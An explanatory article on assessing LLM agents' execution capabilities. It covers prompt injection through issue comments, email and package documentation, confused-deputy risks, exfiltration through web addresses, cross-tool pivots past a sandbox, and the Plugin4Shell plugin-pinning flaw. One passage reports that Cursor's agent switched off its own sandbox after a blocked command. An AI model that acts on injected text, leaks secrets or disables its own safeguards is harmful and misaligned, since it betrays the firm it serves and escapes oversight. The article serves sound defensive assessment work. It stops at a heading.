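# Execution capabilities of LLM agents and the attack paths they open

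## How an LLM agent acts and how it is hijacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot, for example, delete a file. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop: the model chooses a tool call, such as a command to run or an email to send, receives the result, and continues from there. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds its input and carries out the calls. Agents fix bugs, answer support mail and pay out refunds, and to do so they must read text that strangers wrote. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them instead of its user's, which is called a hijack.

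The example throughout is an invented agent that works for a small software firm. It reads issue comments (public bug reports and the discussion under them), package documentation and customer email. It runs commands, writes to the firm's code repository, fetches web pages, sends email and issues refunds.

### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose a developer at the firm asks the agent to fix a bug a customer reported. The harness first assembles the context, the full text the model will receive. It consists of standing instructions, tool descriptions and the developer's request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. The roles, in decreasing priority, are system, developer, user and assistant (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

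The model then produces either a final message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. Here the call contains the name of the issue tracker and the number of the bug report. The harness parses the call, checks it against any permission rules it has, and contacts the tracker with an access token that the firm issued. It appends the tracker's response, including the comments, to the context and sends everything back to the model. The next call might open a source file, and the one after that might run the tests. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

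Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as two expressions:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t) \qquad (E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

The model *f* samples an action *a* given the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr* of earlier actions and observations, and any stored memory *M*. The environment *h* then takes that action and returns a new state *E* and an observation *obs*. An attacker who can write an issue comment that the agent reads controls part of one observation. The comment then stays in the trajectory, and every later action depends on it. Codex keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one, so a comment that entered at the second step is still there at the fortieth, unless the harness has compacted the conversation.

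Only the second expression affects the outside world, and the model does not execute it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a request, and the developer's application runs the operation, or Anthropic's servers do for a few tools such as web search. The model receives the tool's description and the result, but never the code behind the tool. Every action therefore relies on somebody else's authority. The example agent's refunds go through on the firm's payment key, and its shell commands run under the account of the developer who started it.

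The harness also contains the agent's controls, which *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes in its definition alongside the loop, the tool interface and context management. A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, while permissions determine which actions within those limits the agent may take without asking. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the two as separate layers because either can fail alone. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools the user plugs in from outside must enforce their own limits. An agent described as running in a sandbox may therefore have tools that run outside it.

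### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent as its user, for instance in the chat box of a support bot, and tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while it works for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a document. An entry channel is a source of text that the agent reads and an attacker can write to, and the example agent has at least four. Jailbreaking is a related attack in which the user instead tries to get prohibited content out of the model.

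Siu and colleagues define indirect injection as an agent following instructions from an unauthorized source and taking an action that does not serve the user's task. They object that a broader definition, which counts any instruction found in data, ignores who wrote the instruction and what the task is. The example agent has been told by the developer to deal with a bug report, and bug reports often request changes, so it would be useless if it ignored every instruction in the issue tracker. The narrower definition is more precise, but it demands more of a defence, because a person or system must identify both where the instruction came from and what the task is for.

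### Why the model has no firm boundary

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a careless application passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats anything entered in the field only as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same solution for LLMs, because a database engine processes commands and data differently, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

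The roles in the context supply the missing boundary only weakly. Before the model runs, software flattens the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens. Only special markers separate the system's instructions from the user's request and the tool's output, as Hofer and colleagues describe. The same attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to the others) processes all of it, so developers train models to respect the markers. Early models learned to follow instructions without learning which ones to ignore, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026). Current models learn an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer outranks the user and the user outranks the output of a tool. But this is a learned tendency, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts delimiters, role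 labels and written warnings as useful practice that falls short of a hard security boundary.

Inside a model, the style of a text can override its role label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which role a piece of text has. They trained the probes on identical text wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% without any markers. When the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

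Ye and colleagues also found that this confusion predicts hijacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attacker succeeded 2% of the time when measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest. They conclude that the boundary does not exist in the model's internal representations. That seems slightly too strong. Most of the models they tested, which date from 2025, ignored plainly worded injections nearly every time, so training evidently has some effect. They argue that models have memorized familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones. Either way, anyone assessing an agent has to assume that it can be hijacked.

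### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program induced to misuse its authority by someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

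Hardy explains why this is hard to fix. The compiler could block output to its own directory, but the programmers wrote the code before the directory had a name, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could block output to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct until the operators added the licence. Hardy says the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the operators who licensed it, and that it has no way to specify which of the two to use.

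Ambient authority makes such confusion possible. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. On Unix systems, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system checks whether the account running the program has access.

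An agent that runs with its user's rights fits the pattern closely. When the example agent's shell opens a file, the operating system checks the developer's account, but it cannot check whether the developer or a comment on a bug report prompted the action. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) apply to agents Hardy's remark that the compiler serves two masters. One master is now the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever outside text the agent last retrieved.

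Common agent software does little to prevent this by default. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are widely available kits for building agents. All three let a developer decide which tools the model may call, but the developer must add any check on whether a particular call with particular values is allowed. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, he used a fixed malicious output in place of a hijacked model. LangChain's standard code ran the call because it was well formed, redirecting a merchant's payouts to the attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic offers a control product of his own and tested no live service, but neither fact affects the finding about defaults.

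The traditional advice is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a program should hold only the privileges it needs for its job. To fix a bug, the example agent needs the repository and the tests but not the payment key. If the harness withholds the key during that task, a comment on a bug report cannot lead the agent to issue a refund.

### Where the analogy is imperfect

Hardy's solution was to have the user hand the compiler a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. (This is narrower than an agent's execution capability, which is anything the agent can cause to happen outside its own text.) A user with no right to the billing file has no such reference to hand over, so the trick fails. The solution does not depend on the compiler judging requests better. When the user misdirected it with a file name, it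 was still compiling programs and writing output as designed.

An LLM agent can be misdirected in the same way, through a wrong address or account number in a document it trusts. But an attacker can also use text to change what the agent is trying to do, by posing as an administrator, inventing an emergency, or presenting their own goal as a necessary step in the user's task. Hardy's remedy solves only part of the problem because it does not stop the agent from being persuaded. Suppose the harness gives the example agent a reference that permits a refund on one order, up to the price paid. A persuaded agent cannot empty the account, but it can still refund a customer who has no claim. David C therefore calls the LLM an "inherently confusable" deputy and argues that designers should limit the likelihood and damage of an attack, since they cannot remove the flaw.

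An injection can "persuade" a model without giving it an argument that would convince a person. Hofer and colleagues compare two injections that made the same small model send the same unauthorized email. One was a coherent order that claimed authority. In the other, an automated search had surrounded the attacker's request with fragments that make no sense to a human reader. A reviewer who looks only for convincing lies would miss the second injection.

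### The same sentence in three systems

Suppose a document contains a hidden instruction to find the firm's customer list and send it to an outside address, and the model in each of the following systems tries to comply.

The first is a chatbot without tools, into which an employee has pasted the document. It cannot look for the list or send anything, though it may falsely report that it has. The attacker gains influence over the reply, and as long as the software only displays that reply, it can cause harm only if a person believes it. This influence can still matter. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. The candidate needs the system only to produce favourable text.

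An agent that can only search the web cannot reach the customer list either. However, the attacker now influences the agent's next queries as well as its final answer. Those queries affect what the agent reads next, which may include more of the attacker's pages. A query could also include private text already in the context, which the search provider would then receive. The attacker might receive it too, depending on who runs the search and whether the tool opens the pages it finds.

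With a shell, the agent can carry out the sentence as written. It can search the disk for the list and, if the network is open, transmit it. Ye and colleagues built a small version of this case, in which an agent with a shell and a local file of secrets was asked to summarize a web page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server, and some injections succeeded in more than half of the runs. Through the shell, the attacker gains the use of the account it runs under, including any passwords and access tokens that account can read. For planning purposes, David C treats the worst case as the attacker having direct access to the agent's tools. Real attackers usually have less than that, because they must write the instructions in advance and may never see an error message. The theft also fails if the list is on another machine or the sandbox blocks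 outgoing traffic.

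## Listing what an agent can actually do

What an attacker gains by hijacking an agent depends on what the agent can do, so an assessment begins with a list of the agent's capabilities. The list should cover effective capability, which is everything the agent can do with its tools, credentials and surroundings, declared or not. Copying the tool names from the agent's configuration is not enough, because they describe only what a developer meant to provide.

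What an agent can actually do may differ widely from what its tools declare. For example, coding agents rely on Git, a program that keeps the history of a code repository. Even a tool that only uses Git to list changed files can start other programs, because a repository can come with its own Git settings, and some settings name programs for Git to run. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports eight flaws involving Git settings that let a repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no patch at publication.

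A preview window can hide just as much access. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security tested the browsers inside five coding assistants. The vendors had loosened normal browser restrictions to let the assistant preview a local project or read what a tab shows. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a single local file opened in the built-in browser could read the rest of the disk. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

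The list should also include permission to change settings. GCVE's *GHSA-265W-RF2W-CJH4* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, concerns Paperclip, server software that runs agents. Paperclip let agents edit their own settings, including a field that held a command the server later executed. An agent could therefore run commands on the server by editing that field.

### The five-part record

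The assessor records five things for each capability. The first is the operation, described by its effect, such as "sends an email from the firm's own address". The second is which parameters the model controls. If the model writes the email's text but the harness always fills in the address of the customer who wrote in, an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot choose where the message goes. If the model also fills in the recipient, the attacker can use the tool to send private data to anyone.

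The third is the identity and credentials behind the call, which the receiving system uses to decide what to allow. The fourth is every resource that identity can reach through the operation, including those the task doesn't need. The last is whether the result can be undone, and by whom. For example, a developer can revert a bad code change, but nobody can recall a sent email.

### The example agent's list

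The small software firm uses one agent for both programming and customer support. It has five capabilities.

| Operation | Parameters the model controls | Identity and credentials | Resources within reach | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a shell command | The whole command | The account of the developer who started the agent | Every file that account can open, including saved keys and tokens, and every network address the machine can contact | Partly. Backups restore files, but data that has left stays out |
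| Write to the code repository | Files, their contents, the branch | An access token issued by the firm | All of the firm's repositories, although the agent works on one | Mostly. A revert restores the code, but not copies that others have already downloaded |
| Fetch a web page | The full address | No login; the request comes from the firm's network | Public websites, and internal pages that trust the firm's network | No. The server has already received whatever the address contained |
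| Send an email | Recipient, subject, text, attachments | The login of the support mailbox | Any email address, and all customer messages in the mailbox | No |
| Issue a refund | Order number and amount | The firm's payment key, held by the harness | Any paid order, up to $200 per refund and 20 refunds a day | Rarely. The firm would have to ask for the money back |

The agent also has three entry channels that bring in text from strangers as part of its normal work.

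| Entry channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue comments | Anyone with an account on the issue tracker | While fixing a bug |
| Package documentation | The package's maintainers, or whoever takes over their account | While choosing or using a package, whose installation can itself run code |
| Customer email | Anyone who knows the support address | While answering support requests |

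Web pages are a fourth channel, but the agent reads them only through the fetch tool, so they already have a row in the first table.

The refund limits cap what an attacker could take through the refund tool at $4,000 a day. That figure assumes every refund passes through the tool, whose code applies the limits. If a shell command could read the payment key, it could contact the payment provider directly, and neither limit would apply. The refund tool's entry is correct only because the firm's harness keeps the key outside the environment of the shell, which is listed in another row.

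The capabilities in two rows can also combine to open an attack path that isn't apparent from either row alone. Microsoft (2026) described a chain in AutoGen Studio, its tool for building agents, in which a single web page could lead to code running on the machine that hosted the agent. The agent could browse untrusted pages and contact privileged services on its own machine, which accepted its requests because they came from that machine. Microsoft fixed the problem during development, and the affected part never reached the packaged release. The example agent's fetch tool could pose a similar risk, depending on which services on the developer's machine or the firm's network would answer its requests.

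### Checking each entry

The assessor starts with the configuration: the tool definitions, permission rules, installed plugins and, where available, the code behind each tool. The example agent's refund limits appear here. The configuration also shows whether each tool runs inside or outside the sandbox. It does not show what each credential allows, because the issuing service sets those permissions.

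The second check is therefore a search for credentials. The assessor logs in as the agent's account and looks for keys in environment variables (values the operating system passes to every program it starts), configuration files and sessions that a developer has left open. The assessor then looks up each credential's scope with the service that issued it. In the example, this lookup shows that the repository token covers all of the firm's repositories.

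The assessor can test the result with a trial call, such as requesting a $201 refund in the payment provider's test mode, writing to an empty second repository, or fetching a page from a server the firm controls. The evidence should come from the receiving system, such as the server's log, because the agent may misreport whether the call succeeded.

A successful call proves that a capability exists, but a refused call may mean only that one route to it is blocked. Help Net Security explains that Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted a previewed page to its project folder, but the check did not cover background scripts that the page could start. An assessor who tried to read an outside file from the page itself would have been refused and would have wrongly recorded that the page could not reach files outside the folder.

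Asking the agent what it can do does not replace these steps. Its answer may point to a tool the assessor has missed, but it cannot establish what the tool does, because the model's input never includes the code behind it. The example agent can repeat that its repository tool "updates the project", but its input does not include the token the harness attaches to the call. The agent may also invent an answer, or repeat one that an attacker placed in a document it has read.

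An agent also cannot reliably predict its own behaviour. In Forever's test of Cursor, another coding assistant, the agent responded to a blocked command by switching off the sandbox and trying again, although the attacker's page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October. An assessor who had asked the agent beforehand whether it respected its sandbox would probably have been told that it did. Checking whether the agent's account can change the sandbox setting is more useful than asking.

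### How lists go wrong

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software security risks, defines excessive agency in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* as the vulnerability that allows a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output to cause damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. The entry attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the current edition, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August. The new entry seems to keep the same three causes, since they appear in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the software vendor Superblocks.

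Excessive functionality means that the agent has functions it does not need. A developer may add them without noticing, for example by installing an extension so the agent can read documents when the extension can also modify and delete them. Other functions are left over from development. OWASP gives the example of a plugin that a team tries and then replaces with a better one, but that remains available to the agent. A list drawn up from memory will miss the old plugin because nobody on the team thinks of it as part of the product.

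When permissions are excessive, the list includes the operation but gives the wrong resources for it. OWASP's example is an extension that only reads from a database but connects with an account that can also change and delete records. GitHub.dev, a code editor that runs in the browser, is not an agent, but it shows how far access can exceed what a task needs. When a user opens one repository, GitHub passes the editor a token that can read and write every repository the user can reach. The Next Web's *One click on GitHub.dev is all it takes* (2026) reports that security researcher Ammar Askar found a way to steal that token with a malicious notebook file. The example agent's repository token also grants too much access, though on a smaller scale.

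An agent that acts for many people also often has too many permissions, because its developer gives it one powerful account instead of using each user's own. OWASP describes an extension that is meant to read the current user's documents but connects through an account that can open everyone's. The requests don't identify the user, so the document store cannot block access to other people's files. At the example firm, when a support worker asks the agent to answer an email, the agent reads a stranger's text while running under a developer's account. The entry for a shared agent should therefore list the access of the account it uses, even if the person asking has much less.

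An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without independent approval. The last column of the table shows where this matters most. The example agent issues refunds within the limits without approval, and the firm can rarely get the money back. OWASP says rate limits, such as the firm's daily cap, can reduce the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it.

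OWASP illustrates all three causes with an assistant that summarizes a user's email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox and forward private information. The developer could prevent this by choosing an extension that cannot send mail, by connecting with a read-only login, or by requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. But OWASP's scenario only covers leaks through email. If the assistant could also fetch web pages, as the example agent can, the attacker could still extract private information from a read-only mailbox by having the assistant put it into a web address.

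Whether a capability is excessive also depends on the task. Some tasks require a shell, so an agent can be dangerous even when it has only the capabilities its task requires. OWASP's division works well for finding capabilities to remove, but the assessor still has to judge the ones that remain.

Secrets in the agent's environment are easy to overlook because nobody meant to give them to the agent. When Forever's researchers ran their file-reading attack on their own machine, it collected SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), .env files (where developers often store passwords and service keys) and npm tokens (used to publish JavaScript packages). Each secret adds a capability to the list. If the example agent's shell can read an npm token with publishing rights, the agent can publish packages to the firm's customers, even though it has no publishing tool. The table should include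 such secrets until the firm moves them elsewhere.

### When the list changes after review

A correct list can become wrong without anyone at the firm changing the agent. Many agents load plugins, which are bundles of extra features. A plugin may contain skills, which are instruction files for particular kinds of work, and settings for tool servers, which are separate programs that provide tools. A single plugin update can therefore change both what the agent can do and what it has been told to do. Many tool servers use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's developer Anysphere published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for packaging skills and MCP settings together.

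Those instructions can strongly influence what an agent does. Daniel Vaughan cites an experiment in which Yang and colleagues used 2,826 malicious skill files and reported exploitation rates of about 96% on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and 72 to 74% on Qwen Code. A reviewer who approves a plugin therefore needs to know that the agent will keep using the version they read.

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where the agent can download each plugin, often from a Git repository. The marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. Pinning is supposed to guarantee that once someone has reviewed that snapshot, the agent runs the same code from then on (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

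On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR, also known as Air Security, showed that this guarantee failed in four major coding agents. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes the flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Git allows a branch, which is a movable line of development, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore give a branch the same name as the pinned hash and put different code in it. When the agent requested the hash, Git returned the branch's code. The agent never checked that code against the pin, so it reported a clean installation. Gemini CLI had the same problem through a different ambiguous name. Constantin describes the fix as one line of code that checks the received code against the pin and stops if they do not match.

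AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything once the plugin is installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. When the marketplace moved a pin to a newer version, the agent repeated the faulty step and could replace a plugin that had been safe for months. The plugin's code would then have the same access as the employee running the agent, and the attacker would not need to hijack the model.

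The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and changing it later or by taking over someone else's. AIR presents takeovers as common, based on its count of 925 skills in active use that outsiders had taken from their original maintainers, reaching 134,000 agents. The branch trick also depends on the repository's host. GitHub rejects branch names that look like a full hash, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. These requirements make it hard to read AIR's headline claim of "millions of agents affected" as a count of agents that someone could actually have attacked. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter for agents, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. However, all four products did lack the check, and AIR demonstrated working attacks against each.

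AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, released that month, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August. Google confirmed in August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring in favour of a newer agent, Antigravity, so existing installations remain exposed. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its platform blocks the misleading names, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*.

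Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell*, published on 6 October 2026, gives the most recent status. Its check of vendor pages on 27 September found no Copilot change that added the missing comparison, while GitHub's reference page described a pinned installation as immune to branch changes. GitHub was therefore still claiming more protection than Copilot provided. A firm that uses Copilot can reduce the risk by accepting plugins only from repositories on GitHub, but it then relies on the host to make up for a check missing from the agent.

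An assessor may not hear about either the flaw or the fix. Digital Matters found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 covered connection drops, scrolling and plugin loading speed, but did not mention pinning. As of 18 September, Plugin4Shell had no CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to recognize known flaws. The coding agent OpenCode had a flaw that let a malicious tool server run code on a developer's Windows machine while the server and the machine were establishing a login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that OpenCode's maker, which had described malicious tool servers as outside its threat model, fixed the flaw on 28 September without a CVE number or an advisory.

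Each entry therefore needs a date, the agent's version and, for a plugin, the hash of the code on disk, which the assessor compares with the pin. When the version or hash changes, the assessor repeats the trial calls. These checks can miss changes to a remote tool server, because its operator can replace the code behind a tool without altering any file on the firm's machine. For those entries, the firm has to set the date of the next check in advance and trust the operator until then.

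## Tracing what an attacker must achieve

The finished list shows what the agent can do, but not which of those things a stranger can make it do. To find out, the assessor pairs each entry channel with each capability and checks whether an attack path connects them. An attack path is a full chain of steps from text a stranger can write to harm.

### The five conditions

A path is open when five conditions hold at the same time. An attacker who fails to meet any one of them can't use that path.

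| Condition | Depends on | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text reaches the context | Mostly the system | Entry channels, stored memory, tool descriptions |
| The model acts on the text | The model | Nothing at this stage, because the assessor assumes that it does |
| A suitable tool exists, and the model controls the parameters that matter | The system | Tool definitions and the code behind them |
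| The authority behind the tool covers the target | The system | What each credential allows, according to the service that issued it |
| Nothing outside the model stops the call | The system | Sandbox, permission rules, approval steps, limits in the receiving system |

The harness's configuration largely determines which text reaches the context, although an agent that picks its own web pages can add to it. Tool descriptions enter the context before the agent calls any tool, so the operator of a tool server can put instructions there, as *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. Text can also take effect long after it arrives. Simon Willison's *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025) quotes a warning from three Google researchers that an agent may summarize a malicious document, store the summary in memory as a fact, and act on it in an unrelated session.

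Whether the model follows the injected text is the only condition that depends on the model alone. The outcome varies with the model and the attack, but for tracing, the assessor treats it as certain. Lynch and Harang (2025), two security specialists at NVIDIA, call this rule "assume prompt injection" in their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*. A standing instruction that forbids the agent to send data to strangers may make a hijack less likely, but it belongs under this condition too because only the model applies it.

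*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, gives two preconditions for attacks on tools, that the tool is present and that the model controls its parameters. Which parameters matter depends on the attacker's position. If an email tool has a fixed reply address, an attacker who came in through an issue comment can't choose where the email goes. But an attacker who wrote the customer email receives the reply anyway, along with any private data the agent has put in it.

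A tool's permissions determine which targets an attacker can reach through it. If the example agent's repository token covered a single repository, a hijacked agent could damage only that one, whatever instructions the attacker injected.

The last condition concerns controls that a hijacked model can't get around by persuasion. In the Google design that Willison describes, a policy engine intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask about those between $100 and $500. It can also consider earlier events, for instance by holding back outgoing email after the agent has read data from a suspicious source. ClawGuard similarly compares commands, file paths and network addresses with lists of forbidden and permitted patterns. It blocks any call that matches a forbidden pattern, even if the call also matches a permitted one, and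 asks the user about calls that match neither list.

Google's design adds a second layer in which AI models judge whether an action looks risky. Willison doubts the value of that layer, and the Google researchers write that it can't give absolute guarantees. The attacker's text may also mislead the reviewing models, so an assessor should treat such a layer as lowering the attacker's chances rather than closing the attack path.

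Lynch and Harang divide the attack into three steps: untrusted input enters, something open to manipulation (such as an LLM) processes it, and the result goes to a tool. NVIDIA also publishes an "AI Kill Chain" that follows the attacker's work over time through recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. The five conditions split the step between model and tool into three parts because the assessor has to look for each in a different place.

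A path that looks open in the code may still fail in practice. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar trace for five open-source software engineering agents, including Aider and Cline. The tool derives candidate paths from an agent's code and configuration, then runs the agent with its guardrails in place and tries to trigger each one. On average, it found 14 candidate paths and confirmed 8.8 vulnerabilities per agent. Some of the remaining paths may be closed, but in others the test input may have failed. An assessor should therefore find out which condition blocked a path before ruling it out.

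### Fifteen pairs

The example agent has three entry channels (issue comments, package documentation and customer email) and five capabilities (shell commands, repository writes, web fetches, email and refunds), which makes 15 pairs. The firm loads all the tools in every session, so an attacker can reach the same five capabilities through any channel. The assessor can do most of the work with eight checks, three on who can write to each channel and five on each tool's authority and controls. The assessor then goes through the pairs to find cases where the channel changes the result, as it did with the fixed reply address.

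Three of the pairs look like this when traced in full.

| Condition | Customer email to refund | Issue comment to shell command | Package documentation to repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reaches the context | Anyone who knows the support address can write it, and the agent reads it to answer | Anyone with an account on the tracker can write it, and the agent reads it while fixing the bug | The package's maintainer can write it, or someone who has taken over the account, and the agent reads it to learn how to use the package |
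| Model acts on it | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Tool and parameters | Order number and amount, but not who receives the money | The whole command | Files, their contents and the branch |
| Authority covers the target | The payment key covers every paid order | The developer's account can open saved keys and tokens | The token covers all of the firm's repositories |
| Nothing stops the call | No approval needed up to $200 per refund and 20 refunds a day | No sandbox and no rule about commands | The main repository requires a colleague's approval, the others do not |
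| Result | Open within the limits | Open | Closed in the main repository, open in the others |

The refund trace shows why the assessor has to name a harm as well as a pair. The refund tool's parameters don't include a recipient, because the money returns to whoever paid, so nobody can use the tool to send money to an account of their choice. A stranger without an order can still make the firm lose money up to the daily limit, but receives none of it. Someone who has bought the product can get the price back and keep the product.

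In the shell trace, no condition fails, so the firm's only remaining protection is the chance that the model ignores the text.

The repository trace depends on the code host's approval rules, which are set outside the agent. Suppose the firm's host won't accept changes to the main product until a colleague has approved them, but has no such rule for the older repositories. An assessor who checks only the main repository, where the agent normally works, will record the path as closed. But the token also lets a hijacked agent write to the older repositories, perhaps including one that holds the script customers use to install the product. Even in the main repository, the path is closed only if the colleague reads the changes carefully.

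Separating the firm's two kinds of work would remove some pairs and leave nine. If the agent had no email or refund tool while programming, issue comments and package documentation would each be paired with two fewer capabilities. If it had no shell or repository access while answering customers, customer email would also be paired with two fewer.

### A harm that needs two capabilities

Suppose the firm responds to the shell trace by putting the shell in a sandbox without network access. A command can still read a saved key, but can't send it anywhere. The fetch tool can contact any public server, but can't read the disk. An assessor who considers each pair separately will conclude that neither tool lets an attacker steal the key.

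Together, the two tools let a hijacked agent leak the key. The agent can read the key with a shell command, whose output returns to the context, and then include it in a web address to fetch, since the model writes the full address. The fetch tool runs outside the sandbox, so the request bypasses the sandbox. Dehghantanha uses the term "cross-tool pivot" for an attack in which one tool sets up another, and warns that such attacks are hard to detect because the individual steps can appear benign.

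Checking combinations quickly becomes a lot of work. Five tools give 20 ordered pairs of different tools, or 60 routes when each pair is combined with each of the three channels. If the agent takes ten steps and can choose any of the five tools at each, there are $5^{10}$ sequences, almost 9.8 million.

### Autonomy levels

How freely the model directs the work determines whether anyone can list all the paths. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* distinguishes four levels. At level 0, one request leads to one model call. At level 1, the system makes several calls in a preset order, as when a script has a model summarize each customer email and then files the summary. At level 2, the model makes choices at fixed points. It might classify an email as a bug report, a refund request or a general question, and so select one of three prepared routes. At level 3, the model decides freely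 whether, when and how to use tools, changes its plan as it goes, and determines when it has finished. The example agent is at level 3.

A level 1 system has one path, which its designer knows before the system runs. A level 2 system has several paths but no loops, so the designer can list them all. For instance, three decisions with three options each produce at most 27 paths. A level 3 system contains a loop, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. NVIDIA considers it generally intractable to list these paths in advance or to predict which one a given input will produce.

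This limit applies to sequences of steps. Lv and colleagues' tool maps components instead, so it could still find candidate paths in agents that run in loops. It draws each part of the agent as a node and connects two nodes when one part calls, controls or passes data to the other. A route from an entry point to a critical operation then counts once, however many times the agent repeats the loop. The 15 pairs rely on the same simplification. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) starts from each sensitive operation and works backward to what it depends on, without yet treating the operation as a vulnerability. For the example agent, that would mean starting with the refund tool and asking what text could influence a refund.

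A map of this kind also allows a rough measurement. Dehghantanha defines the privilege-escalation distance (PED) as the smallest number of steps between any untrusted input and any privileged action:

$$\mathrm{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

Here *G* is the map, *U* the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions. In a coarse map of the example agent, an issue comment leads to the model and the model to the shell, so the distance is two. Adding an approval step makes it three. The measure is useful for comparing two versions of the same agent, but by default it counts every step equally, so an approval that a tired developer clicks through adds as much distance as a strict sandbox.

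### Taint tracing

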